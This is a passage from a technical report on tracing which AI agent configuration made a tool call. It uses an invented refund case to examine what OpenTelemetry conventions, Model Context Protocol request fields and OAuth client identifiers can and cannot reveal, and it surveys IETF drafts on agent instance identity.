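Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications and tool servers to communicate. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP, also at the Development stage. Wang explains that they cover spans on both sides of the connection and how trace context passes between them. If both programs follow the conventions, the tool server's span joins the harness's trace, and the investigator can follow a call from one to the other without matching timestamps.

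Two attributes help when that link is missing. `mcp.session.id` identifies a session between a client and a tool server, and `jsonrpc.request.id` identifies one request within it. The request ID is often a small number that starts again with each session, so matching a request across the harness's and tool server's logs requires both IDs. This would close one of the gaps between the retailer's four logs.

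Neither attribute identifies an agent. All twelve configurations could open sessions with the refund server, and a session ID does not show which one opened the session. The investigator can use the two values to find the right harness record, but whether that record identifies the agent depends on what the harness wrote in it.

### Why the prompt is usually missing

OpenTelemetry says instrumentation should not capture a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, since it treats them as sensitive and often large. Developers who want this content can record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to places such as test environments. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. The format of that reference is still marked "TODO" in the documentation.

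Tool definitions are also Opt-In, because they can be long. In the newer wording of the attribute list, OpenTelemetry advises against default recording only for their optional properties. The description of the tool that ran is Recommended on the `execute_tool` span, so an edit to the description of `issue_refund` could show up there, but an edit to another tool's description would not, even if it led the model to choose a refund over, say, a referral to a person.

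Privacy is a strong reason to leave out customers' messages, but a weaker reason to leave out the retailer's own system prompt, which may contain no customer information. The conventions group the two together, though a developer can record the system prompt without the messages by turning on only `gen_ai.system_instructions`.

Telemetry can also identify the prompt without containing its text. Instrumentation may let a developer attach a hook, a piece of custom code that receives the instructions, the messages and the span, and can add attributes to the span. The retailer could use the hook to compute a digest of the system prompt and record only the digest. Because the hook should run whether or not the program keeps the trace, it could also save each prompt text the first time it appears. OpenTelemetry has no agreed name for a prompt digest, so an outside auditor would have to learn the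 retailer's name for it. The nearest attribute is `gen_ai.prompt.name`, which identifies a prompt by a name such as `analyze-code` and would stay the same if someone rewrote the text.

### Agent names as identifiers in practice

Because agent IDs are so often absent, monitoring products rely on names. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* requires agent spans to include the conversation ID, agent name and operation name. Its list of attributes does not include the agent ID. Honeycomb groups spans by agent name in its timeline, and warns that duplicate or missing names make it impossible to tell agents apart during an investigation. It asks developers to give every agent a unique name and not to let subagents inherit their parent's. Spans without an agent name appear under "Unknown".

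In effect, Honeycomb uses the name as an identifier. That can work within one team, but nothing ensures that names are unique. If the marketing team's agent were also called "support-router" and sent its telemetry to the same place, the timeline would show the two agents as one.

Honeycomb notes that Claude Code sets the conversation ID, the tool name and the call ID, but no agent name. It suggests adding a rule that writes "Claude Code" as the agent name on every span, then replaces it with the subagent's type where there is one. This makes the timeline readable, but it gives every ordinary Claude Code session in the company the same agent name.

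Another recommendation in Honeycomb's guide is more useful to an investigator. Its sample code for running a tool writes the agent name `support_agent` and the conversation ID directly onto the `execute_tool` span, though the conventions list neither for that span. This adds a few bytes per call and lets an investigator identify the agent, at least by name, even if the parent span is missing.

### Do the general attributes already solve this?

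An engineer who runs ordinary services might reply that none of these gaps needs a new standard. An agent is software, and OpenTelemetry has long had attributes for identifying software. They describe a "resource", the program that emits the telemetry, and they accompany every span from that program. The `execute_tool` span therefore comes with the harness's details even though its own table has no agent attribute, and it keeps them if its parent is lost. Four of these attributes bear on the refund:

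| Attribute | What it identifies | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| `service.version` | The release of the service, as its developers number releases | Any change made without a new number |
| `service.instance.id` | One running copy of the service | The copy's configuration, unless another record gives it |
| `vcs.ref.head.revision` | The revision of the source code, such as a Git commit | Uncommitted edits, and anything loaded from outside the repository |
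| `container.image.repo_digests` | The exact packaged image that the service runs from | Anything that the service loads after it starts |

OpenTelemetry labels the stability of each attribute separately. `service.version` has long been stable. Before building searches on the source and container attributes, a team should check their stability labels in the release it uses.

The reply is right that an image digest identifies a harness build better than any attribute in the generative-AI conventions. It also passes the contents test, which a version string fails. If a team packs its prompts, tool definitions and settings into the image, the digest covers most of the deciding code, because any edit to them produces a new image with a new digest. The retailer could then use the digest and the exact model name from `gen_ai.response.model` to identify a single configuration, except for any changes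 the model's provider makes without changing the name.

Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on where a team keeps its prompts. Many teams keep them outside the image, in a dashboard or a prompt-management service, so that they can edit the wording without a new release. The image digest then stays the same when the prompt changes. Each of the retailer's three harness builds runs with either of two prompts, so the prompts are not part of the build.

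The general attributes also describe whichever program emitted the span, so on a span from the tool server, `service.version` is the tool server's version. If one process runs several agents, they all share its attributes. Agents that run on Anthropic's SDK all report the service name `claude-code` by default, so Anthropic tells developers who run several to override it. An older edition of Anthropic's monitoring guide lists the Claude Code version as an attribute that is off by default. A company with those defaults could not have used its telemetry to separate sessions before and after the harness bug of March 2026.

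### What remains of the twelve candidates

The two sets of attributes cover the five parts of the deciding code unevenly:

| Part | Where OpenTelemetry puts it | Present by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness build | `service.version`, source revision or image digest | If the team has set it |
| Prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Tool definitions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Not in full |
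| Settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature` and similar | Recommended for most of the listed settings |
| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |

The Recommended settings include temperature and the maximum length of a reply. The random seed is Conditionally Required, so instrumentation must include it if the request sets one. The general list doesn't include reasoning effort, which Anthropic lowered in Claude Code in March 2026.

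Suppose the retailer keeps the complete trace of the $4,800 refund, with default settings and the harness release number in `service.version`. The tool span's own attributes don't rule out any of the twelve configurations. Neither does the `invoke_agent` span, because it has no agent ID and all twelve share its agent name, "support-router", and version, 1.0.0. The release number narrows the candidates to four. The response model then narrows them to two, provided that the model's provider reports different names for the two versions. OpenTelemetry requires the exact name of the model that answered, which can differ from the name requested. In its examples, the request is for `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`.

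The last two configurations differ only in their prompts, and no default attribute distinguishes them. The one indirect clue is `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, the number of tokens (word fragments) in the model's input, which instrumentation should normally record. If the retailer still has both prompts and the full conversation, an engineer could rebuild the input with each prompt and see which one matches the recorded count. This fails if both prompts have the same number of tokens.

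The retailer could have avoided this reconstruction with a few lines of code that recorded the system prompt or its digest, or raised the agent version with each new prompt. That code has to be in place before the refund happens. Otherwise, the retailer knows which build and model to examine but cannot tell whether the older or newer prompt led to the refund.

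## What the Model Context Protocol tells a tool server about its caller

The retailer can put a prompt digest in its own telemetry. But another team or company may run the refund server, which can log only what it receives. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

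MCP has three roles. The host is the application that runs the agent (the retailer's harness in the refund case). Inside the host, a client handles the messages to one server, so a host that uses five servers has five clients. The server offers tools and runs them. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* describes hosts or clients as sending requests on behalf of agents. The agent has no role in the protocol, and requests have no standard field for its identity.

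The revision in force in December 2026 dates from 28 July. The maintainers had planned the next one for December, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November moved it to 30 March 2027.

### The refund request, field by field

Under the July revision, the retailer's harness might send this request (the access token is left out):

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Method: tools/call
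MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order": "81-2207", "amount": 4800},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "shop-support", "version": "3.2.0"},
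     "traceparent":
       "00-7c1e5b0d93fa4e2286a1d4c0be93f512-5d2a90b47e18c36f-01"}}}
```

| Field | Who sets it | What the server can check | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client name and version | The host's developer | Nothing | One request, though the next usually repeats it |
| Session ID | Nobody since July 2026; before that, the server | Under older revisions, that it had issued the ID | Under older revisions, one session |
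| Request ID | The client | Its format | Until the response arrives |
| Tool name | Usually the model | That the tool exists, and that header and body agree | One request |
| Arguments | The model, the harness or both | That they fit the tool's schema | One request |
| Trace context | The harness's telemetry code | Its format | One trace |
| Other metadata | The host's developer | Whatever the two developers have agreed | One request |

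A client can send a tool server its name and version, which the host's developer writes into the code that creates the client. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the official specification, recommends that clients include both on every request but does not require it. The protocol does not verify these values. According to the specification, they are for display, logging and debugging, and developers should not rely on them for security decisions.

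Before July, a client sent its name and version once, in an opening exchange called the handshake. The server could answer with a session ID, which the client then had to repeat on every later request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the handshake was mandatory but the session ID was optional. To find the client behind a tool call in an older log, an investigator therefore has to trace the call back to its handshake. This may be impossible if the server issued no session ID or did not log the handshake.

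**Sessions.** The July revision removed the handshake and protocol-level sessions to make scaling easier. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that a session tied a client to the one machine that held its state, so operators could not spread requests freely across many machines. The change also helps investigators, because each logged call can now include the client's name. However, Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, explains that programs keep using the older protocol until a developer opts in to the new one. A log from December 2026 may therefore follow either version.

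A server that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a half-finished refund, can now issue its own identifier. The model passes it back as an ordinary argument, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement describes. This identifier links the calls that concern one refund, but it does not show which agent made them. A shared connection does not show that calls have a common origin either, because a client may mix unrelated requests on it, so even calls a second apart could come from different customers' conversations.

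The client gives each request a **request ID**, which is a string or a whole number, and the server copies it into the response. The ID only has to differ from those of the same sender's unanswered requests, so a client may reuse an ID once it has received the response. Because IDs can repeat, an investigator without a session ID may have to match requests by time.

One refund can also involve more than one request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a client whose connection breaks before the response arrives has to resend the request with a new ID. If the server had already paid the customer and has no protection against duplicates, a single decision by the model could produce two payments. The server may also pause a call to ask the user for confirmation, and the client then retries the original call with the answer attached. An investigator could mistake these two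 requests for two refunds.

**The tool name and arguments.** Over HTTP, the client repeats the tool's name in a header so that network equipment can route the request without reading its body. Google notes that the server rejects a request if the tool names in its header and body don't match. This check catches malformed messages but does not show who chose the tool. The schema check has a similar limit, since the arguments for a $4,800 refund can be valid even if the refund breaks the retailer's rules.

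The `_meta` field contains the client information and any other details about the request. Only the protocol version and the client's capabilities are required, and a server must reject a request that lacks either.

The optional `traceparent` value has four parts: a format version, the trace ID, the ID of the caller's span and a flag for whether the caller may have recorded the trace. If the refund server logs this value and the retailer has kept the trace, the value is the best link the protocol offers between the two logs. SEP-414, the protocol proposal that documented these keys, was meant to stop projects from breaking each other's traces by using different names for the keys.

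Developers may also add their own keys, normally with a prefix based on a domain name, such as `com.example.shop/config-digest`. The retailer could send a digest of its whole configuration with every refund, without any change to MCP. The refund server's developer would have to know about the key and set the server to log it, and the server would still rely on the harness to report the digest correctly.

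### Why the client name does not identify the agent

The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's official C# library describes client information as identifying "the client software". In the refund example, that software is the harness. Its developer sets the name and version when building it, but the prompt and model version may change later. Each of the retailer's builds therefore sends the same client information whichever of its four prompt and model combinations it runs.

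Several agents can also share one client. Suppose the support agent starts a subagent to read a receipt, and the subagent then calls the refund server. The harness can send both agents' calls through the same client, so the server receives the same name and version for both. A developer could make the log more informative by giving every subagent a separate client with its own name. But the developer would still choose those names, so they would have the same weaknesses as any other agent name.

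The client name also identifies only the last program in a chain. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*, a Japanese trade press report from November 2026, describes MCP servers that run an agent loop in the background while Claude does other work. If such a server called the refund server, the refund server would receive the name of the client the intermediate server used. It would receive the name of the host where the customer's message arrived only if one of the programs passed that name on separately.

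If the harness sends its release number as the client version and the refund server logs 3.2.0, four of the twelve configurations remain possible. The harness's own telemetry records the same release number, so combining the two logs does not narrow the set further.

The server's copy is still useful because whoever runs the harness cannot edit that copy afterwards. If a vendor ran the harness and the retailer ran the refund server, the vendor could not later blame build 3.1.0 without explaining why its program had reported 3.2.0.

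However, the server cannot verify the version that the caller reports. If a developer types the number by hand and forgets to update it, a newer build will also report 3.2.0, and the investigator may rule out the configuration that issued the refund. A program using the retailer's stolen credential could also send "shop-support 3.2.0", in which case the code responsible would not be among the twelve candidates.

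### Proposals to add agent identity

In late November 2026, none of the accepted or final proposals on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's list added a field for agent identity to MCP requests. The project's working draft then kept the July rules on client information.

The maintainers plan to work on this problem. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security as one of five priorities. According to the roadmap, MCP authorization assumes that a person approves access in a browser, but callers are increasingly agents that run in the cloud while the user is absent or that delegate narrower authority to subagents.

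In mid-November the working group for agent identity was still forming. The roadmap, which describes current thinking and not firm commitments, gives it two tasks:

- Finalize the MCP specification for Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which a caller proves that it holds a private key tied to its access token. Someone who copied the token without the key could not use it.
- Define a standard way for an agent to reach a server under its own identity or one that a user has delegated to it. One candidate is SEP-1933, Workload Identity Federation, in which the platform running a program vouches for it, so the program needs no stored secret. SEP-1933 was not on the list of accepted and final proposals.

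*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes a more detailed design, though most of its sections are placeholders. Carleton is one of the two maintainers responsible for MCP's agent-identity work, but he published this as an individual, exploratory draft that does not represent the position of his employer, Anthropic.

Carleton starts from the problem that the person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to issue credentials for it, so every agent in an installation ends up sharing one credential and the server cannot tell which agent took an action. In his design, the platform that hosts the agents signs a short-lived statement containing a permanent agent identifier that is never reassigned. The statement can also contain a display name such as "Support Triage Agent", which may change and which nobody should use for attribution.

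This identifier would distinguish the refund agent from the marketing team's agent of the same name, and the platform's signature would make it hard to forge. It would not help identify which of the twelve configurations made the call, because all twelve belong to one agent and would share it. The draft does not require a new identifier when someone edits a prompt, and it leaves runtime attestation out of scope.

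*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a layer around existing MCP messages that would give agents cryptographic "passports" and sign each message. It too is an individual draft and not part of official MCP. The signature on a refund request would show which key signed it and that nobody had altered the request since, but would not by itself show which prompt or model version produced it.

### The case for leaving identity to authorization

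The designers have a good reason to keep identity out of self-reported fields, because any program can write any name in `clientInfo`. A tool server can, however, check whether an access token came from an authorization server it trusts. Without such a check, an "agent ID" field would give developers another value that looks authoritative but doesn't prove who the caller is.

Existing standards could also provide much of what is needed to identify agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth and existing standards for identifying workloads to agents, and defines no new protocol. An agent may call ordinary web services as well as MCP servers, so an identity scheme that worked only inside MCP would cover only some of its actions.

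The maintainers also want to keep MCP small. The MCP group that handles authorization proposals asks whether each one belongs in the core specification, an extension or another standards body. *MCP Maintainers Outline Enterprise Security Roadmap at Dev Summit*, a panel summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that Nick Cooper of OpenAI said identity, observability and governance would progress as separate projects within the foundation.

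These arguments are persuasive about who is calling and what that caller may do, but less so for tool servers that run on the same machine as the host and communicate through standard input and output. MCP's authorization framework covers only HTTP. Under the specification, local programs should instead take credentials from their environment, so a local server may have no token that identifies its caller.

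Authorization doesn't identify the code that decided to make the call either. When the retailer rewrites its refund prompt, the agent's permissions stay the same, so the authorization server doesn't need to issue a different identity. The lack of verification is a weak reason to leave configuration details out of requests, since MCP already carries an unverified client version for logging. Requests could also carry an unverified configuration digest under an agreed, optional key. If the harness reported the digest correctly, it would narrow the four candidates to one. Some vendors might not want every tool server to know when they had edited a prompt, but they could omit the key.

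### The tool's name has the same weakness

The harness's log also doesn't reliably identify the server's code. It records a call to `issue_refund`, but the server's developer can change the code or description behind that name without changing the name. The specification recommends that servers include their name and version in each result, but, like the client's, these are unverified.

A server sets how long clients may reuse a saved copy of each tool list, and it can notify clients of changes if they have asked it to. The model may therefore choose a refund after reading a tool description that the server has already replaced. To find out what the model read, an investigator needs the harness's copy of the description, or a digest of that copy and the text that matches it.

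A tool server can now also supply some of the agent's instructions. ITmedia describes a feature, in public beta in Claude and Claude Code, that lets servers provide skills, including step-by-step workflows. These skills change with the server, and users do not have to install anything. If the retailer's agent used such a skill, a digest the retailer computed at deployment would not reflect later changes to the skill.

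Abdi's unofficial proposal, *MCP SEP* (2026), would have servers publish a signed history of their changes. Sharif's draft would add signatures to tool definitions so a harness could detect an altered description. But a change history contains only what the server's operator reports, and a signed definition need not match the code behind the tool. The retailer would still need separate evidence of which server code paid out the $4,800.

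## What an OAuth client identifier names

The refund request also carried an access token, the only evidence about the caller that the refund server could check for itself. An authorization server issues such tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on somebody's behalf without holding that person's password. An investigator can trace the token to a client identifier. For the $4,800 refund, this identifies the right client, but not which of the twelve configurations sent the request, because they all share that client.

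### From registration to refund

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, publishes OAuth in numbered documents called RFCs. In the terms of the core document, RFC 6749, the retailer's harness is the client and the refund server is the resource server. Access usually takes four steps:

1. A developer registers the harness with the authorization server, which issues a client identifier and often a client secret, a kind of password for the program.
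2. The harness sends a user's browser to the authorization server. The user logs in there, reads which application wants what access, and approves. The authorization server then sends the browser back to an address that the developer registered, along with a short-lived code.
3. The harness exchanges the code for an access token, which is valid for a limited time and a limited set of actions.
4. The harness attaches the token to each call. The refund server checks the token's origin, expiry and permissions before it runs `issue_refund`.

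When an agent acts on the retailer's own authority, its harness skips the consent step and gets a token by presenting the client's credential. Either way, one token can cover many calls, so the authorization server may have only one log entry for an hour of refunds.

RFC 6749, as quoted in Datacadamia's *Oauth*, defines the client identifier as "a unique string representing the registration information provided by the client". It is unique only at the server that issued it. If the retailer registers the same harness with a second authorization server, the harness gets a second identifier, which need not resemble the first.

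The identifier therefore names an entry in one server's records. The definition mentions neither a build nor a running copy, and the retailer can ship a new harness, rewrite the prompt or start fifty more copies without changing the registration.

An OAuth client identifier is public, and RFC 6749 forbids servers from relying on it alone to authenticate a client, so the client needs a secret or private key. Any program that holds that credential can obtain tokens in the client's name, including an old build that is still running.

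### Three ways to obtain an identifier

The oldest way to get a client identifier is to describe the application in a web form. The server then generates an identifier unique among its clients. According to *The Client ID and Secret*, many servers use something like a random string of 32 characters, because a guessable identifier makes phishing slightly easier. The developer copies the string into the application's settings. Every copy of the application with those settings has the same identifier, and updating the application doesn't change it.

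Registration forms are impractical when a program has to connect to servers that its developer has never dealt with. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Richer, Jones and colleagues, 2015), published as RFC 7591, lets a program register itself by sending a description and receiving an identifier in reply. It recommends that each instance of a program get its own identifier, but a server may give many instances the same one. Separate registration suits programs on customers' own machines, because they can't hide a secret that ships with every copy, but each copy may be able to protect its own.

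A program that saves its dynamically registered identifier can keep it through many updates, whereas one that registers at every start gets a new identifier each time, even when its code is the same. Richer and colleagues expect some browser-based applications without long-term storage to register repeatedly, and they allow servers to expire old registrations so that unused identifiers don't accumulate. An investigator who found two client identifiers in a log could not tell from them whether they came from two builds, two copies or two launches of one copy.

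RFC 7591 has separate fields for the software itself. The developer chooses a `software_id`, which should stay the same across all copies and versions, and a `software_version`, which should change with any update. A record of an agent needs a similar pair of values.

The pair helps less than it might because both fields are optional, and Richer and colleagues let each developer decide what counts as an update. A team that regards prompts as content rather than software could rewrite one without changing the version. The program also sends these fields to the authorization server when it registers, not to the refund server when it makes a call. If nobody amends the registration after an update, the authorization server still has the old version on record.

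The client supplies its own software ID and version, and a rogue program could copy those of a legitimate one, so servers have to treat both as self-asserted. They can look for inconsistencies, such as a familiar software ID with unfamiliar redirect addresses. If a program is meant to have only one registered copy, a server should be suspicious of a second registration with the same ID and version.

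A software statement is a signed file in which the developer or a third party vouches for details such as the client's name and software ID. Its values override any unsigned ones, and the authorization server can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it. But developers typically ship the same statement with every copy of the client, and anyone who gets hold of it can present it. Richer and colleagues warn that a statement is usually not enough to identify a piece of client software fully. If a vendor had signed a statement for build 3.2.0, the retailer could show that the vendor had described such a build, but not that build 3.2.0 was the program that registered.

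With the newest method, the developer chooses the identifier and does not need to register the client. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) uses a secure web address as the identifier, such as `shop.example/agents/support.json`. The authorization server fetches the document at that address and reads the client's name, redirect addresses and public keys. Unlike a random string issued by one server, the address can identify the client at every authorization server that accepts this method. It also shows whose domain the client belongs to.

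All copies of the software that use the same address share an identifier, and an update doesn't change it. Developers have a strong reason to keep the same address, because an authorization server treats a new one as a new client, and users' earlier approvals may not carry over. A developer could reveal the build by publishing a separate document for each release, but might then have to ask every user for consent again each time.

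The document's contents can change while its address stays the same, and Parecki and Smith advise servers to fetch it again periodically. The document can include `software_version`, since it draws on the same list of fields as dynamic registration. An investigator would need the document as it stood on the day of the refund, so the authorization server or the retailer needs to keep dated copies. The retailer also has to keep its domain registered, because anyone who bought the domain after it lapsed could take over the client's identity.

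| Method | Who chooses the identifier | Do two copies share it? | Does an update change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual registration | The authorization server | Yes, if they have the same settings | No |
| Dynamic registration | The authorization server | Preferably not, but the server may allow it | Only if the program registers again |
| Address of a metadata document | The developer | Yes, unless the developer publishes several addresses | Only if the developer changes the address |

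### What the shared client conceals

The retailer registered one client by hand and copied its identifier and secret into all three harness builds. The client identifier in the refund server's log could therefore have come from any of the twelve configurations. Checking the token more carefully would not show which one made the call, because all twelve can obtain valid tokens.

Registering a separate client for each harness build would have left four candidates, no fewer than a build number in the request would have. But each client would have had its own secret, so a program could not have claimed to be another build just by sending a different number. Registering a separate client for each configuration would have left one candidate, provided that nobody had copied a secret from one configuration to another.

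Sharing a secret also makes a leak more damaging. Richer and colleagues advise servers not to issue the same secret to several instances, even when those instances share an identifier, because anyone who obtains it can pose as the client. After a leak, the candidate set would have to include programs that the retailer never wrote.

### Tokens for a user, an agent and a subagent

An ordinary access token may identify a client and a user, but it has no place to record a chain of agents. RFC 8693, the standard for token exchange, adds a way to record one. A program sends the authorization server a token it already has, and may add an `actor_token` to prove who is acting now. The server returns a new token for the next step. This token can include an `act` claim, a named value that identifies the actor. One `act` claim can contain another, so a token can record several handovers.

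Suppose that a support manager, Maria, has authorized the support agent to issue refunds in her name. The agent starts a subagent to read a receipt and pay the claim. The subagent sends the authorization server the agent's token, together with proof of its own identity. The server checks both and decides whether the subagent may act. It then issues a token like this one, often with narrower permissions than the original (the expiry time and signature are left out):

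```
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "aud": "refunds.shop.example",
  "client_id": "shop-support",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "refunds.issue",
  "act": {
    "sub": "receipt-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-router"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies Maria, whose authority the refund uses. The outer `act` identifies the subagent that made the call, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that started the subagent. If the refund server logs these claims, an investigator can get the whole chain from one record. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors such as `support-router` are included for information only, and the refund server must ignore them when it decides whether to allow the call.

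The `act` claim is only as precise as the identifiers the issuer puts in it. This token uses agent names, so any of the twelve configurations of "support-router" could have started the subagent. McGuinness, an independent author of several OAuth drafts, describes the problem in the blog post *client instances are actors not new clients*. A company can establish that "planner-agent" acted for Alice, but not which running copy did so, and therefore cannot decide whether to revoke one instance or disable the whole client.

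The chain also omits any agent that never requested a token. If the subagent uses its parent's token, which is easy when both run in one harness, only the parent appears. The chain ends wherever a server switches to its own credential. If the refund server does this when it calls the payment service, the payment service logs the refund server as its client and has no record of Maria or either agent.

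### Drafts that would identify the running copy

*OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to identify which running instance of a client made a request, separately from the client itself. The client's metadata lists the services that may vouch for its instances. One of those services, perhaps a workload identity system such as SPIFFE, signs a statement about an instance, which the instance presents when it requests a token.

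If the instance acts for Maria, the token has Maria in `sub` and the instance in `act`. If it acts on its own behalf, the instance goes in `sub`. The authorization server also ties the token to a key that the instance holds.

The design is still changing. In May, McGuinness reused the existing `actor_token` field and added an appendix on why a dedicated field was unnecessary. The June revision, McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), introduced a dedicated field. McGuinness has since replaced that draft with another.

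McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It addresses the retailer's problem directly: a platform registers one client and runs many agents under it, and the servers they call, including MCP servers, receive only the shared identifier. The draft defines four claims:

| Claim | Required? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_instance_id` | Yes | One agent session, task or running copy |
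| `agent_platform` | No | The software that runs the agent, for example a product and its major version |
| `agent_model` | No | The main model configured for the instance, with an optional version |
| `agent_runtime` | No | Evidence about the computing environment |

None of these covers a prompt, a tool definition or a setting. If the retailer recorded the model's version and the claim reached its logs, the twelve candidates would fall to six. A full harness build number in `agent_platform` would reduce them to two, but the draft's example gives only a major version, which all three builds might share. The instance identifier could narrow the set to one if the retailer also recorded each instance's configuration and specified whether "instance" meant a session or a running copy.

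The model claim describes the model configured when the statement was issued. An instance may send some requests to a fallback model without making the claim invalid, so the claim could mislead an investigator who took it to describe a particular call. A client that renews its token without a new statement gets the old details again. The agent platform's own control software typically vouches for the instance, in which case the claims are based on the platform's own records.

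Under the draft, once a client has registered for this scheme, the authorization server must normally refuse a new token to any instance that doesn't identify itself. Otherwise an instance could avoid attribution by leaving out the claims that identify it.

A separate IETF (2026) draft on attestation-based client authentication lets an instance prove that a trusted party has checked it. McGuinness notes that the draft doesn't define how the resulting access token should represent the instance. The authorization server could therefore have good evidence of which instance requested the token without the token containing any. The instance may also present its attestation to the refund server, but this would help the investigator only if the server logged it.

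Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload that needs its own identifier and credentials, so that the services it calls can authenticate it. In their February text, they also require systems to preserve the user's context for access decisions and record it in audit trails when the agent acts for a user. That record would include Maria's part in the refund, but not necessarily the prompt the agent was running.

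None of these drafts is a finished standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. Adoption by a working group indicates wider support, but the text can still change, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews it. The revision history of the IETF's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2025) shows that the OAuth group has had its own version of the metadata-document proposal since October 2025. The revision numbers for attestation and SPIFFE below come from the references in Parecki and Smith's November text.

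| Draft | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID metadata document | Working group | Revision 03, November 2026; expires 6 May 2027 |
| Attestation-based client authentication | Working group | Revision 09 in May 2026; revision 12 by November |
| SPIFFE client authentication | Working group | Revision 03 by November 2026 |
| Client instance assertion | Individual | Last revised 24 June 2026, then replaced |
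| AI agent instance profile | Individual | Revision 00, 4 July 2026; expires 5 January 2027 |

Most of the July profile's rules depend on the client instance assertion, so McGuinness will have to adapt the profile to the replacement. A company that built its audit records around these claims now would be relying on names that may change.

### Software and instance at the IETF

Since 2015, RFC 7591 has defined client software separately from a client instance, which is one deployed copy of that software. IETF working groups are still discussing how this distinction should apply to agents. At an interim meeting on 1 June 2026, the OAuth group considered leaving agent identity to WIMSE, the IETF group that works on identity for running programs. The IETF (2026) minutes describe McGuinness's proposal as somewhat different, because it keeps an instance's identifier separate from that of its class.

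IETF participants are also discussing how to divide the work between the groups. In the July IETF minutes, Brian Campbell, who works on drafts in both groups, suggests using WIMSE inside a trust domain and OAuth outside it. The retailer would then use WIMSE between its own harness and refund server, and OAuth for calls to an outside payment company. An investigator would have to connect two kinds of identifier for one refund.

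The two groups held a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. According to Flanagan, participants discussed the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers. She observes that people in the field have not always distinguished a piece of software's identity from that of a particular instance. She gives the example of a subagent, and asks what the service that receives its request needs to know. Her account is short and mentions no decision. It is reasonable evidence that the question was still open, especially alongside the earlier minutes, but it gives little indication of how the groups will answer it.

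The level that matters most for the refund is the configuration, which lies between software and instance. "Software" can cover every build of a program, as `software_id` does, while an instance is one running copy. Hundreds of copies might run the same configuration. Even if OAuth tokens identified both the software and the instance, the retailer would still need its own records to trace the instance to its prompt.

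### Judging OAuth by its own purpose

An OAuth client identifier can stay the same when an agent's code or prompt changes. This frustrates investigators but helps with access control, which is OAuth's purpose. Maria authorizes a support agent rather than build 3.2.0 with a particular prompt. If every edit created a new client, she would have to approve the agent again each time and would probably stop reading the requests.

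Flanagan also argues that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. A service may be able to verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Richer and colleagues add a privacy concern, since an identifier unique to the copy of the software on one person's device could be used to track that person.

This is a good reason to use a stable client identifier when deciding whether the support agent may call `issue_refund` at all. It is a weaker reason to have all three builds share one client, because the retailer has other access decisions to make. Suppose, as before, that only the newest harness build may issue refunds above $1,000. An authorization server has no basis for applying that access rule when all three builds present the same identifier and secret.

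Sharing a client also makes it hard to withdraw access from just one configuration. If one is issuing wrongful refunds, the retailer can disable the client, which stops all twelve configurations from obtaining new tokens, or leave the client active and risk more wrongful refunds during the investigation. In either case, tokens that servers have already accepted may remain valid for a while. Identifying instances would allow a narrower response, which is why McGuinness presents it as a matter of authorization and containment as well as audit.

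User consent can also miss changes in an agent's behavior. Parecki and Smith let authorization servers ask for fresh consent when a client's metadata changes significantly, but rewriting an agent's prompt doesn't change the metadata, even if it makes the agent much more willing to pay doubtful claims. Ordinary software can also be updated without a new consent request, but an agent's behavior can change through a text edit, without a software release.

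The retailer could register a separate client for each harness build under the existing standards and give only the newest build permission for large refunds. The new clients would not require new consent from users, because the refund agent runs on the retailer's own authority. When the retailer retires a build, it should disable the client but keep the registration record, because an identifier in an old log is of little use if nobody can look it up.

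A team could also register a client for every configuration, but if it edits its prompts weekly, it would soon be managing permissions for dozens of clients. Most of those edits don't require different permissions. Recording a configuration digest with each tool call would distinguish the same configurations without changing any permissions.

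## What investigators have been able to reconstruct

The refund case is invented. It shows which questions a set of logs would leave unanswered, but not how often real investigators get stuck on them or what the consequences are. There is little direct evidence on either point, and it comes mainly from a small pilot study from May 2026 and an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After the attack, both Hugging Face and the owner of the agents published what they had worked out.

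### A pilot on six kinds of agent record

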